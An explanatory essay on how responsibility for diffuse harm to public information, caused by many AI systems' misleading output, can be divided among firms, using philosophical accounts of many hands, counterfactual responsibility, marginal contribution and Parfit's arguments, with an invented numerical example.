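# Dividing responsibility for a diffuse harm among many AI systems

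## What is a diffuse harm, and what is to be divided?

Chatbots, search summaries and automatic text generators now produce much of what people read, and some of that text is false or poor. Suppose one company's chatbot gets a detail of a vaccine's history wrong and a blogger copies the answer, another company's tool fills a few hundred travel pages with invented detail, and a third company's tool writes reviews of products that no reviewer bought. Hardly anyone would notice any one of these items, and deleting it would make no meaningful difference to how well informed the public is. Together, they may still leave people knowing less or unsure what to believe. Philosophy, economics and law all bear on who is responsible for that loss, and for how much of it.

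A *diffuse harm* is a harm spread thinly over a population, in which no single act has an identifiable victim. Air pollution is a familiar example. A *contributor* is any system, firm or person whose conduct adds to the harm. Huang and Siddarth made an early comparison between AI and pollution in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, written in the days of GPT-3. They described public information online as a commons, a resource that everyone uses and nobody can easily close off to others. They argued that generative models depend on this commons for training and may degrade it by adding material of unknown quality faster than people can.

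Some harms, by contrast, have an identifiable victim and a traceable cause. In *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek recounts that Apple reportedly suspended its AI-written summaries of news alerts after the BBC complained of false notifications under its name. The notifications could be traced to Apple, and the BBC had every reason to complain because its reputation had suffered. Some events cause both kinds of harm. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80 percent. The outlets are identifiable victims, but their readers, and the many people who would have heard the news from those readers, also lost a little each.

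In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. When an AI product made errors or was attacked, the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67 percent of cases. For damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power, the figure was 2 percent. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that because such harms fall on everyone, no single affected person can hold the company to account, so the harm never becomes a financial risk worth telling investors about. This explanation is plausible, but their data support it less firmly than they support the gap itself.

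A diffuse harm can occur without anyone obviously misbehaving. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class the erosion of public knowledge as a systemic risk, which can arise from collective dynamics even if every AI system behaves acceptably. A company could therefore contribute to the harm even if its own product would pass any reasonable inspection.

### How public information is said to degrade

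The literature describes four main ways AI output could make public information worse: false content, high volume, loss of trust in true content, and loss of variety. These mechanisms are claimed, and the evidence on the size of their effects is uneven.

False content is the most obvious example. Şimşek points out that models produce fluent but false statements, and that persuasive falsehoods now take little effort to make, while checking them still takes paid work by people. However, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found no evidence that AI text has made the web less accurate. They sampled newly published English-language websites from the Internet Archive for 33 months, up to May 2025, and tested whether months with more AI text also had a higher rate of factually incorrect statements. The correlation was slightly negative and statistically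 indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence against a collapse in accuracy, but 33 monthly data points can't rule out a modest effect. Most of the US adults they surveyed believed that accuracy was falling.

The sheer volume of AI-generated text could do damage even if the average page were no worse, because readers, editors and fact-checkers have limited time. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. A month earlier, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, had found signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English-language pages, though on more than a third of those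 published since ChatGPT's release. Both teams used the same web archive and main detection tool, but Bestvater and colleagues counted only the pages the tool flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors. Such choices probably explain much of the gap. The restriction to English doesn't explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

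Neither figure measures harm. AI text is most common on the least connected sites, such as those of dog-walking services and pizza restaurants, and a restaurant that uses a chatbot to polish its home page misleads nobody. AI text in news is more of a concern, but its share is smaller. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9 percent of US news articles are partly or fully AI-generated.

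The third mechanism is that once people know anyone can fake a video, they can dismiss a real one. This helps people with something to hide, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, applies the idea to members of the public who reject unwelcome but genuine information because they suspect it might be a deepfake. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) goes further, arguing that as fakes become ubiquitous, people may reasonably discount digital evidence altogether. Everyone would then face what he calls an epistemic tax, the extra effort of establishing what happened and who said what. He supports this with documented cases, including fraud and election interference. These cases can show that faking is cheap and effective, but not how far trust has fallen across a population.

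Loss of variety is a subtler harm. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses the term "knowledge collapse" for a progressive narrowing of the set of information available to people. It grants that sameness of output is not in itself a problem, since a model trained to be more accurate will also give fewer different answers. According to *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), the feared harm requires both models that give similar answers and a public that comes to rely on them. Dolezal and colleagues did find that AI-written sites were on average 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. Both similarity scores were low, though (0.070 for AI-written sites and 0.053 for the others, where 1 would mean the same content), so the web is still far from uniform. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) describes how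 AI-written articles narrow the range of coverage where human reporting was already varied, but can widen it where human reporting was uniform.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose several systems contributed to a harm of this kind. Calling a contributor responsible can mean any of four things, and an argument about how to divide responsibility goes wrong when it switches between these meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish the four in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military AI, reports a similar list as questions: what made this happen, who is answerable for it, who is liable for it, and whose duty was it, or is it, to do something about it?

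*Causal contribution* is the broadest meaning. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The test identifies causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed, so anyone who wants to say that one system caused half of a harm and another a fifth needs another rule.

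*Blame* requires more than causation. A contributor is to blame only if it could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of some standard of care. If a firm that emits half of all the misleading text took every reasonable precaution, and a much smaller firm knew its system was defective but released it anyway, the smaller firm is more to blame.

*Liability to pay* depends on legal rules that vary by jurisdiction and type of claim. In common-law negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm within the scope of that duty. Each of these elements depends on there being a claimant, but a diffuse harm has millions of possible claimants, each with a loss too small to make suing worthwhile.

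*A duty to prevent* concerns future harm and belongs to whoever holds a particular role. A regulator or a search company may have a duty to keep public information reliable even if it wrote none of the misleading text.

Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot bear blame or liability, because they are not legal persons and a system that cannot choose to act differently is not a moral agent. On this standard position, a statement such as "system A accounts for half of the harm" can only be about causes. Blame, costs and duties go to the firms and people behind the system. Moving from a system's causal share to the responsibility of these firms and people runs into the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce.

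Dividing responsibility for past harm also differs from dividing a limit on future harm. With past harm, the amount of damage is fixed, and a record of what each contributor did helps determine how much to attribute to each. With future harm, a regulator starts with a *total limit*, the most harm or harmful output tolerated from all systems together, and decides how much of it each system may use. Because the limit applies to future conduct, the regulator need not divide it according to past conduct. It could consider how useful each system is, how cheaply its developer could reduce the harm, or whether to leave room for companies that don't exist yet. Heavy past output increases a firm's share of last year's damage, but under a rule that gives permits in proportion to past output, it also increases the firm's allowance for next year.

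### An invented example

In a made-up example, three systems, A, B and C, emit 5, 3 and 2 units of misleading output, 10 units in all. A *system* here means one deployed AI model with its product. How systems are counted is a choice that affects the shares, because a company could sell the same model under two names and appear as two contributors.

The *harm function* H(q) gives the harm that results from a total quantity q of harmful output. The four harm functions below all give 10 units of harm at q = 10, but they differ at smaller quantities.

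| Harm function | Formula | q = 2 | q = 4 | q = 6 | q = 8 | q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | H = q | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Accelerating | H = q²/10 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Saturating | H = 2.5 × min(q, 4) | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold | H = 10 if q ≥ 8, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the linear case, each misleading item does the same damage however many others are in circulation, so the total harm is the sum of the damage from each item. For example, a wrong answer about a medicine's side effects misleads the person who asked just as much when other misinformation is rare as when it is common.

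In the accelerating case, each further item does more damage than the one before. The first unit of output adds 0.1 units of harm and the tenth adds 1.9. This can happen when output overloads defences. In *Industrialized Deception*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) warn of misleading content at a volume that overwhelms fact-checking and moderation. Checkers catch most of it while they can keep up, but more and more gets through once they fall behind. Harm can also accelerate through training data, because developers train new models on the web that earlier models helped to write. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that even a collection of models trained on their joint output can eventually degenerate.

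The saturating case is the reverse, because the first 4 units do all the damage and the remaining 6 add none. For example, most people who search for a little-known subject read only the first few results. Once misleading pages fill those places, most readers won't see any further misleading pages.

In the threshold case, no harm occurs until output reaches 8 units, and then all of it occurs at once. The public's trust in recordings and documents might behave roughly like this. People go on treating videos as evidence, with the occasional mistake, until there are so many fakes that they stop, which is the outcome Ferrara fears. After that, a few more fakes make little difference because people already distrust what they see. Real trust would presumably decline gradually, and at different times for different groups, so the sharp step is a simplification.

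The example simplifies in other ways. It treats a unit from A as interchangeable with a unit from C, although a false statement on a widely linked site probably reaches more people than the same statement on a rarely visited page. It sets harm at zero when the three systems produce nothing, although people also mislead one another without AI. It also takes the quantities 5, 3 and 2 as known, when in practice someone would have to establish them by audit. Someone who knew only the totals, 10 units of output and 10 of harm, could not tell which of the four functions applied.

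## Why is it hard to hold anyone responsible when many contribute?

Even a perfect audit of what A, B and C each emitted would not settle who was to blame for the harm. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described this "problem of many hands" among government officials long before anyone raised it about AI. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) rejected the two usual answers, which were to blame whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the group as a whole. Thompson argued for judging each official personally, by what that official caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

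The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts, she listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with dismissing software errors as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and owning software without being liable for it. The other three barriers make the problem of many hands worse. For example, a company that calls its chatbot's false statements an inevitable quirk of the technology is in effect denying that it contributed to them.

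*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011), which uses climate change as its example, proposes defining the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a later book by van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, has a stricter definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in which the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a collective responsible for an outcome but not any of the individuals. An oil company is such a collective, but three rival AI developers with no agreement between them may not be, so the 2011 definition suits them better.

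### How the conditions for blame can fail

When many contribute to a harm, each may have an excuse under at least one of the conditions for blame: causation, control, knowledge or wrongdoing.

*Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that computers can obscure the causal connection between what people do and what eventually happens. When the harm is diffuse, there may seem to be no connection at all. In the saturating case of the invented example, 4 units of misleading output are enough to do all the damage, and any two of the three systems emit at least 5. Removing any one system would therefore not have prevented the harm.

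Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses the excuse that this invites: if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. He objects that if the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others in turn, and then no one is responsible. He therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had nothing else been sufficient to produce the outcome. All three systems pass this test. Without A, for example, B and C would both have been needed to reach 4 units. (Whether a contribution that made no difference should count for anything is a separate dispute.)

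Each firm controls its own output but not the total. In the saturating case, a firm that withdrew its product would have lost its customers and left the public just as misinformed. Its managers could truthfully say they had no way to prevent the harm.

Contributors may also lack the knowledge that responsibility requires. Under the threshold function, where harm starts at 8 units, C's managers might release 2 units in good faith without knowing that A and B were about to supply the other 8. For Thompson, ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and an executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, so long as mistakes of that kind were probable. A firm that releases a text generator can predict that some pages will mislead people, even if it can't predict which pages or which people. It has a better excuse for not knowing what everyone else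 is emitting than for not knowing what its own product does.

Finally, there may be no wrongdoing. Standards of care usually apply to one product at a time, so each product may meet them even if the same error rate would be intolerable across hundreds.

Not all of these failures are good excuses. *Being implicated*, a paper on guilt and indignation, describes a man pinned under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him calling and walk on because the site is dirty and the weather is bad. Any two of them could have lifted the beam, but none could have done it alone, and the man dies. No single person's indifference explains his death, yet it seems right to be indignant with all three about it. Each had a good reason to go and look, whatever the others did. An AI firm that skipped a cheap and obvious check on its product would be in a similar position, even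 if the check would have changed nothing by itself.

Thompson thinks investigators could pursue individual responsibility much further than they usually do. He suggests, for example, describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm" from an oil spill, but possible to name the people who neglected the usual precautions at the well. With AI, the equivalent would be to ask who released a search tool without testing it, rather than who degraded public information. This makes blame easier to place, but only for the careless release. Thompson accepts that even after blaming everyone who deserves it, the damage can exceed the sum of what those individuals did.

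### Who could have prevented it?

In 2025, Pavel Naumov, working with Junli Jiang and Jia Tao, published several papers that treat part of this problem mathematically. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. A *responsibility gap*, which some writers call a responsibility void, exists if a bad outcome occurs and no single agent is counterfactually responsible for it. *Diffusion* of responsibility exists if more than one agent is counterfactually responsible.

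The standard example in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) is a river with two factories on it. In the example, 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish, and each factory dumps either all the pollutant it has stored or none. If both dump, the result depends on how much each had stored.

| Factory A | Factory B | Who could have guaranteed that the fish lived? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
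| 20 kg | 10 kg | A | Only A is responsible |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B, each alone | Diffusion |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither | Gap |

Suppose the factories in the 20/20 case decide simultaneously, and A dumps its waste while B does not. A has killed the fish by itself, and most people would blame it. But A is not counterfactually responsible, because it couldn't have ruled out that B would dump as well.

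The definition comes from the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. Harry Frankfurt formulated that principle in 1969 to attack it. In his counterexample, a neuroscientist is ready to make a person perform some act, but the person does it unprompted. The person could not have avoided the act, yet still seems responsible for it. A gap in the formal sense therefore means that nobody could have prevented the harm alone, which is a weaker claim than that nobody deserves blame.

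Gaps can shrink if agents take turns. If factory B sees that A has held back, B can save the fish, and is responsible if it doesn't. If A has already dumped 20 kg, B can't save them and the gap remains. Jiang and Naumov then call A *second-order responsible*, meaning responsible for the gap, because if A had held back, someone would have been responsible for any deaths. They prove that when agents each act once, in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some level. With many agents, this may mean being responsible for a gap in responsibility for a gap, and so on.

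Taking turns doesn't always help. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of US states where a death row prisoner is spared only if both the clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life by agreeing. Taking turns also can't remove diffusion that already exists. If two factories could each have saved the fish when choosing at the same time, each can still do so when they choose in order.

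The best-known way to avoid a responsibility gap is to give one agent the power to decide. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that, if agents know all earlier moves, a procedure with two possible outcomes has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decisions unfold, at some point one agent could guarantee either outcome. In the paper's example, a dean can settle a question herself or pass it to a committee of three. If she passes it on, no committee member can be sure of determining the result, but the dean remains responsible because she could have decided the matter herself.

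This exact match no longer holds when agents don't know everything that has happened. Someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the long one, but it would be unreasonable to blame them for not doing so, since they didn't know which was which.

Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a related result in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* for decisions that agents take in turn, with full knowledge of earlier moves. Two agents can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator from the start. With more than two, every procedure that avoids diffusion is an elected dictatorship, although some elected dictatorships still have diffusion. The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous choices, such as a majority vote by paper ballot, which avoids diffusion without a dictator.

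These theorems are less bleak for someone who only cares about harm, because they apply to responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. In the example of the factories with 10 kg each, both factories are responsible whenever the fish die, so there is no gap in responsibility for the harm, and neither factory is a dictator. The first theorem counts a gap here only because, when the fish live, neither factory could have guaranteed their death. Jiang and Naumov consider only bad outcomes and report that many non-trivial procedures then have neither gaps nor diffusion. But they also prove that checking a given procedure for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking it for gaps is Π₃-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution.

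### What carries over to AI firms

The definition of counterfactual responsibility still applies, because it doesn't require the agents to have met or agreed on anything. Suppose a separate firm runs each of A, B and C, and each could have cut its output to zero. In the threshold case, either A or B could have prevented the harm alone, but C could not, because A and B emit 8 units between them. Responsibility is therefore diffused between A and B, and C has none. In the saturating case there is a responsibility gap, because no firm could have reduced the harm on its own.

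The saturating case has the same structure as Jiang and Naumov's example of three factories with 20, 10 and 10 kg of pollutant. The largest factory's pollutant is enough to kill the fish by itself, and so is the combined pollutant of the two smaller ones. If the largest factory decides first, it is second-order responsible for the deaths. Firm A would likewise be responsible for the gap if it had entered the market first and the others could see what it had done.

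The theory also fits less well because it applies only to outcomes that either happen or don't, whereas public information can get worse by degrees. In the linear case, who is responsible depends on the threshold for the bad outcome, even though the firms' conduct stays the same. If the threshold is 10 units of harm, any of the three firms could have prevented the outcome, so all of them are responsible. If it is 6 units, only A could have prevented it, and if it is 4, none of them could have.

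The theory also assumes a fixed list of agents and a known rule for how their choices lead to harm. The results about taking turns assume that agents act one after another and that each sees what earlier agents did. But AI firms update their products continually, new firms keep entering the market, no firm knows what all the others' systems are producing, and nobody knows the rule that links those outputs to harm.

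Perhaps the largest difference is that the theorems are most useful to someone who can design the procedure. A university can decide when its dean has the final say, but nobody has similar authority over competing developers unless a government creates it. Thompson's remedy faces the same difficulty. He would give named people the job of watching how an organisation works and correcting its structure, so that they can be blamed for neglecting that job however many people contribute to the next disaster. These overseers should be both independent and well informed, which is hard because much of the best information comes from friends on the inside. A company's directors can appoint such people, but across an industry the structure that needs correcting is the market, and the obvious overseer is a regulator.

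### Does AI add anything new?

Da Silva (2024) observes in *Responsibility Gaps* that philosophers were already arguing about responsibility gaps in governments and companies, and that some deny such gaps exist. Unlike Naumov, AI ethicists often use the phrase for harm done by a machine that cannot bear responsibility, when no human controlled the machine enough to be responsible instead.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that this supposedly new gap reduces to one of two older problems, many hands or collective agency. An extended abstract by Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, outlines the argument. The gap depends on a failure of control, so we have to ask what kind of agent the AI system is. If it isn't a moral agent, or is one that cannot be responsible, the problem is many hands. If it is a moral agent that can be responsible, we should understand it through the idea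 of a responsible collective agent, which some philosophers already apply to companies.

Both options make sense for one firm with many employees. The staff who built a faulty chatbot are many hands, and the firm is at least a plausible collective agent because it has a board, a budget and a way of making decisions. Collective agency looks much less plausible for separate producers. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a merely random collection of people has no cooperation or other relationship that would create a further entity to hold responsible, so there are only the individuals. Competing developers are not quite random, since they copy one another and train on much of the same web, but they don't decide together how much misleading text to produce.

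One could still hold a group responsible without treating it as an agent. Jiang and Naumov describe the standard approach as blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by coordinating. In the saturating case, A and B could have reduced the harm together, and so could A and C, but B and C could not. A belongs to both groups, so this approach at least singles A out. But it spreads responsibility among each group's members, and it assumes that the firms had a realistic chance to coordinate.

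That leaves the problem of many hands, which occurs twice when the producers are separate: among the people inside each firm and among the firms. The chain from developer to user adds more hands. Holding each company liable for whatever its staff do may solve the problem inside firms, but it doesn't show how much of the total harm belongs to each company. Llorca Albareda's reduction is therefore persuasive about the kind of problem this is but offers little help in solving it. He accepts that AI adds some things, including new objects of responsibility, such as huge datasets and training criteria, and a greater impact because AI systems are so numerous and widespread. That greater impact is important for a harm that exists only because there are so many systems.

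Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too many responsible people, contrary to those who worry about gaps in responsibility. By "responsible" he means answerable, or owing others an explanation and justification of one's conduct. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck can't just tell the parents that it had nothing to do with him. When a self-driving car crashes, the engineers, testers, regulators and users may all be in the lorry driver's position. It is impractical to call all of them to account, and arbitrary to pick out a few.

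Kiener's view handles shared causation better than the formal definition does. If two assassins fire at once and either bullet would have killed the victim, neither could have prevented the death alone, but Kiener holds both fully responsible. If both bullets were necessary, he also holds both answerable for the whole death. He follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, cut into smaller slices as more people join in. On this view, firms A, B and C could all be answerable even if their case has a gap in Naumov's sense. The two positions are compatible because Naumov's is about the power to prevent harm, while Kiener's is about who owes an explanation.

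Kiener's account doesn't fit separate producers perfectly, however. He defines overdetermination by causes that are each sufficient for the outcome but not necessary, and joint causation by causes that are each necessary and together sufficient. In the saturating case, B and C are neither sufficient nor necessary, so they meet neither definition. They could probably still meet his broader requirement of a causal contribution, unless A's pages had filled the search results before theirs arrived. In that case, B and C would resemble what he calls pre-empted backups, which would have caused the harm if something else hadn't, and which he doesn't hold responsible.

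The obligation requirement is a bigger problem. Drivers clearly must try not to hit pedestrians, and the obligations in Kiener's AI examples, such as a wrong diagnosis or a biased hiring decision, are just as clear. It is less obvious that a chatbot company has an obligation to protect public information as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues found a 2 percent disclosure rate for this group of societal harms, which suggests that companies don't usually treat them as their own problem, although disclosure to investors isn't a test of moral obligation. It is also unclear whom the company would answer to. The lorry driver owes the child's family an explanation, but when the public becomes slightly less informed, millions of people have some claim to one, and hardly any of them know they have lost anything.

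Answerability can't divide the harm, either. Kiener says that a contributor either is answerable or isn't, though a larger contribution may strengthen the duty to answer and make it appropriate to question that contributor first. He accepts that other kinds of responsibility may vary with causal contribution, but says that how they vary depends on one's theory of causation. He also distinguishes causing part of an outcome from partly causing it. In the linear case, A causes 5 of the 10 units of harm, but in the threshold case, the public's loss of trust is one indivisible event, so no separate part of it belongs to A. Three firms can each fully explain the same event, but if each had to pay for all 10 units of harm, they would pay for 30 in total.

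## Is a system responsible only for the difference it makes?

An obvious alternative to making every firm pay for the whole harm is to charge each system only with the difference it made. A system's *marginal contribution* is the harm with everyone active minus the harm with that one system removed:

marginal contribution of *i* = H(all) − H(all but *i*)

In the accelerating case, removing A would leave 5 units of output, which would cause 5²/10 = 2.5 units of harm instead of 10. A's marginal contribution is therefore 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. The other figures come from the same subtraction.

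| Harm function | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Accelerating | 7.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| Saturating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The total harm is 10 in every row, but only the linear contributions add up to 10. In the accelerating case, the last units of output do the most damage, and that damage is counted against more than one system. Removing A takes output from 10 units down to 5, removing B takes it down to 7, and removing C takes it down to 8, so all three figures include the damage done as output rises from 8 to 10 units.

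In the threshold case, A and B each account for the whole harm and C for none of it, although C emitted two-thirds as much as B. In the saturating case, no contributor accounts for any of the harm. The saturating case is an example of *overdetermination*, in which the harm would have occurred in full even if any one contributor had been absent.

A sum above the total isn't an arithmetical mistake. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post, gives the example of a debate that one side wins by two judges to one. The winner and both of those judges can each truthfully say that the victory depended on them, and there is still only one victory. But a regulator who billed each firm for its marginal contribution would collect 16.2 units for 10 units of damage in the accelerating case and nothing in the saturating case. Scaling the accelerating figures down would give about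 4.6, 3.1 and 2.2, but no scaling can turn three zeros into 10. (The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging a system's added harm over every order in which the systems could have arrived.)

The results also depend on what counts as one system. If A's owner sold five products emitting 1 unit each, removing any one of them would leave 9 units, still above the threshold. Each product's marginal contribution would then be 0, although A's was 10 as a single system. In the accelerating case, the same split would raise the owner's total marginal contribution, summed across products, from 7.5 to 9.5.

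### Parfit's case against shares

The philosopher Derek Parfit didn't consider the failure to add up an objection, because he thought it was a mistake to look for shares at all. In *Dilemmas*, Carter retells two imaginary rescues from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

In the first, rising water has trapped 100 miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save 10 other people alone. The other four would still save the miners, so 110 people would live rather than 100. But on the share-of-the-total view, the fifth person should join the others on the platform, because each person's share of the 100 lives would be 20, which is more than 10.

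In the second rescue, only four people are available and all four are needed. One of them could instead save 50 other people alone. On the share view, each person's part in the joint rescue counts as saving only 25 lives, so this person should leave, and 50 people live instead of 100.

Marginal contribution gives the right answer in both cases. The fifth rescuer adds nothing in the first, and each of the four adds 100 lives in the second. The credit in the second case therefore adds up to 400 lives when only 100 were saved, but Parfit accepted this because each rescuer does save 100 people with the help of the others.

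The same reasoning applies to preventing harm. Suppose that harm saturates, and a regulator has only enough staff for one project. A emits half the misleading output, so its proportional share of the harm is 5 units. If the regulator assumes that banning A would prevent those 5 units, it will ban A rather than run a media literacy programme that would have prevented 1 unit. The ban prevents no harm, because B and C still emit 5 units of output between them, which is enough to cause the full harm. Chappell (2021) argues in *Parfit's Ethics* that dividing the total by the size of the group yields no moral insight. What matters is which available act leads to the best result.

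This is a convincing argument about what to do next. It is less helpful for deciding who should pay for damage already done. Three flatmates who split a heating bill equally don't assume it would fall by a third if one of them moved out. They need some way to divide the cost. Parfit's cases are compatible with shares of this kind, as long as nobody mistakes a share for the effect of removing a contributor.

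### What people do together

Overdetermination is harder for the marginal view. Neither of the two assassins in Kiener's example made the victim worse off, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong.

Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. To exclude bystanders, he defined the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Chappell illustrates this with Sam, who is about to kill someone, and Jane, who kills the victim first because it is the only way to save another innocent person. If Jane would have killed the victim regardless of Sam, both belong to the group and both act wrongly. If she killed the victim only because Sam was about to, Sam alone makes up the group, since the victim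 would have lived if Sam had held back.

This has an odd implication for competitors. If B and C publish junk pages only because A already does, and would stop if A did, then A alone is the group that harms the public. If B and C would have published anyway, they belong to that group too. It would be hard to tell which is true of real firms, and each has an interest in claiming that it published only because its competitors did.

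Parfit also noticed that there may be more than one smallest group. If five people stand on a platform that needs four, any four of them would have been enough.

Four years later, Parfit (1988) withdrew the argument in *What We Together Do*, a rough, unfinished draft, and claimed that we never need to appeal to what people do together. The draft distinguishes acts that are right given all the facts from acts that are right given what the person has reason to believe. Suppose ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The third gate is certain not to be the best choice given all the facts, but it is the right choice on the evidence, because closing either of the others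 would save only five on average. Parfit says that blame should depend on whether an act is right given what the person has reason to believe.

This explains most versions of the two assassins. If neither knew about the other, each expected to kill someone, and each is as blameworthy as a successful murderer. If they agreed on the killing, each made it more likely that the other would shoot, so making the agreement had a bad expected effect. The case is harder if they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire. Here Parfit resorts to motives, such as whether they were obeying orders. This is his weakest answer, and it covers the case most like that of rival AI developers, who have no agreement but can see one another's products on the market.

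For pollution and similar harms, Parfit adds that holding back is worthwhile if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will do the same, so long as it requires no sacrifice. In the saturating case, withdrawing B alone doesn't reduce the harm. But if A is withdrawn too, withdrawing B cuts output from 5 units to 2 and harm from 10 to 5. If B's managers think there is a 10 percent chance that A will be withdrawn, withdrawing B prevents an expected 0.5 units of harm. That may not justify giving up a product, and Parfit accepts that a pointless sacrifice makes the outcome slightly worse.

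Parfit also doubts that it can matter whether someone adds to the work of other people or of nature. In his example, a torturer's innocent nephew is invited to press a button that will make many victims' pain imperceptibly worse. The machines are already half-primed, and his uncle says that lightning did it. If the wrong lay in joining a group, the nephew would need to know whether the cause was really lightning or other torturers pressing their buttons. Parfit thinks the objection to pressing is the same either way. Similarly, C's effect on the public doesn't depend on whether the misleading pages already online came from A and B or from people spreading rumours.

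Parfit's argument supports marginal contribution as a guide to what each firm has reason to do. He does not use it to divide blame and, like Zimmerman, warns against assuming that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out. His argument does not settle how to divide responsibility for a past harm.

### Can an act too small to notice do harm?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines thousands of factories with smokestacks so tall that their toxins spread across the country. Nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory, and one molecule makes no difference to anyone's health. But people breathe in molecules from thousands of factories and fall ill. Each owner can apparently say truthfully that their factory hurt nobody. This is a problem for consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, since these acts seem wrong because of their results. Philosophers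 call it the inefficacy problem, or the problem of collective impact.

One solution is to hold each of *n* owners responsible for 1/*n* of the illness. Kagan rejects this as creative bookkeeping, because belonging to a group that does damage doesn't show that one's own act did any. He argues instead that individual acts do make a difference.

Some cases have a hidden trigger. *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011), a post on Chappell's blog, explains Kagan's argument using chickens. One purchase probably won't change how many chickens a farm raises. But if the farm adjusts production in batches of N, each purchase has a 1/N chance of triggering a change of N chickens. The expected effect is 1/N × N, or one chicken. If the batch size is 100, about 99 buyers in 100 change nothing, but no one knows beforehand which buyer will trigger the change.

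The same reasoning can turn the threshold case back into the linear one. Suppose the firms know that trust will collapse by the time output reaches 10 units, but consider every threshold up to that point equally likely. Since A and B together emit 8 units, C makes a difference only if the threshold lies between 8 and 10. The chance of that is 20 percent, so C's expected contribution is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of harm. For A and B, the chances are 50 and 30 percent, so their expected contributions are 5 and 3 units. The three contributions add up to the full 10 units of harm.

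This result holds only for a particular kind of uncertainty about the threshold. If the firms knew that the threshold was between 6 and 10, and still considered every point in that range equally likely, A's expected contribution would be 10, B's 7.5 and C's 5, for a total of 22.5.

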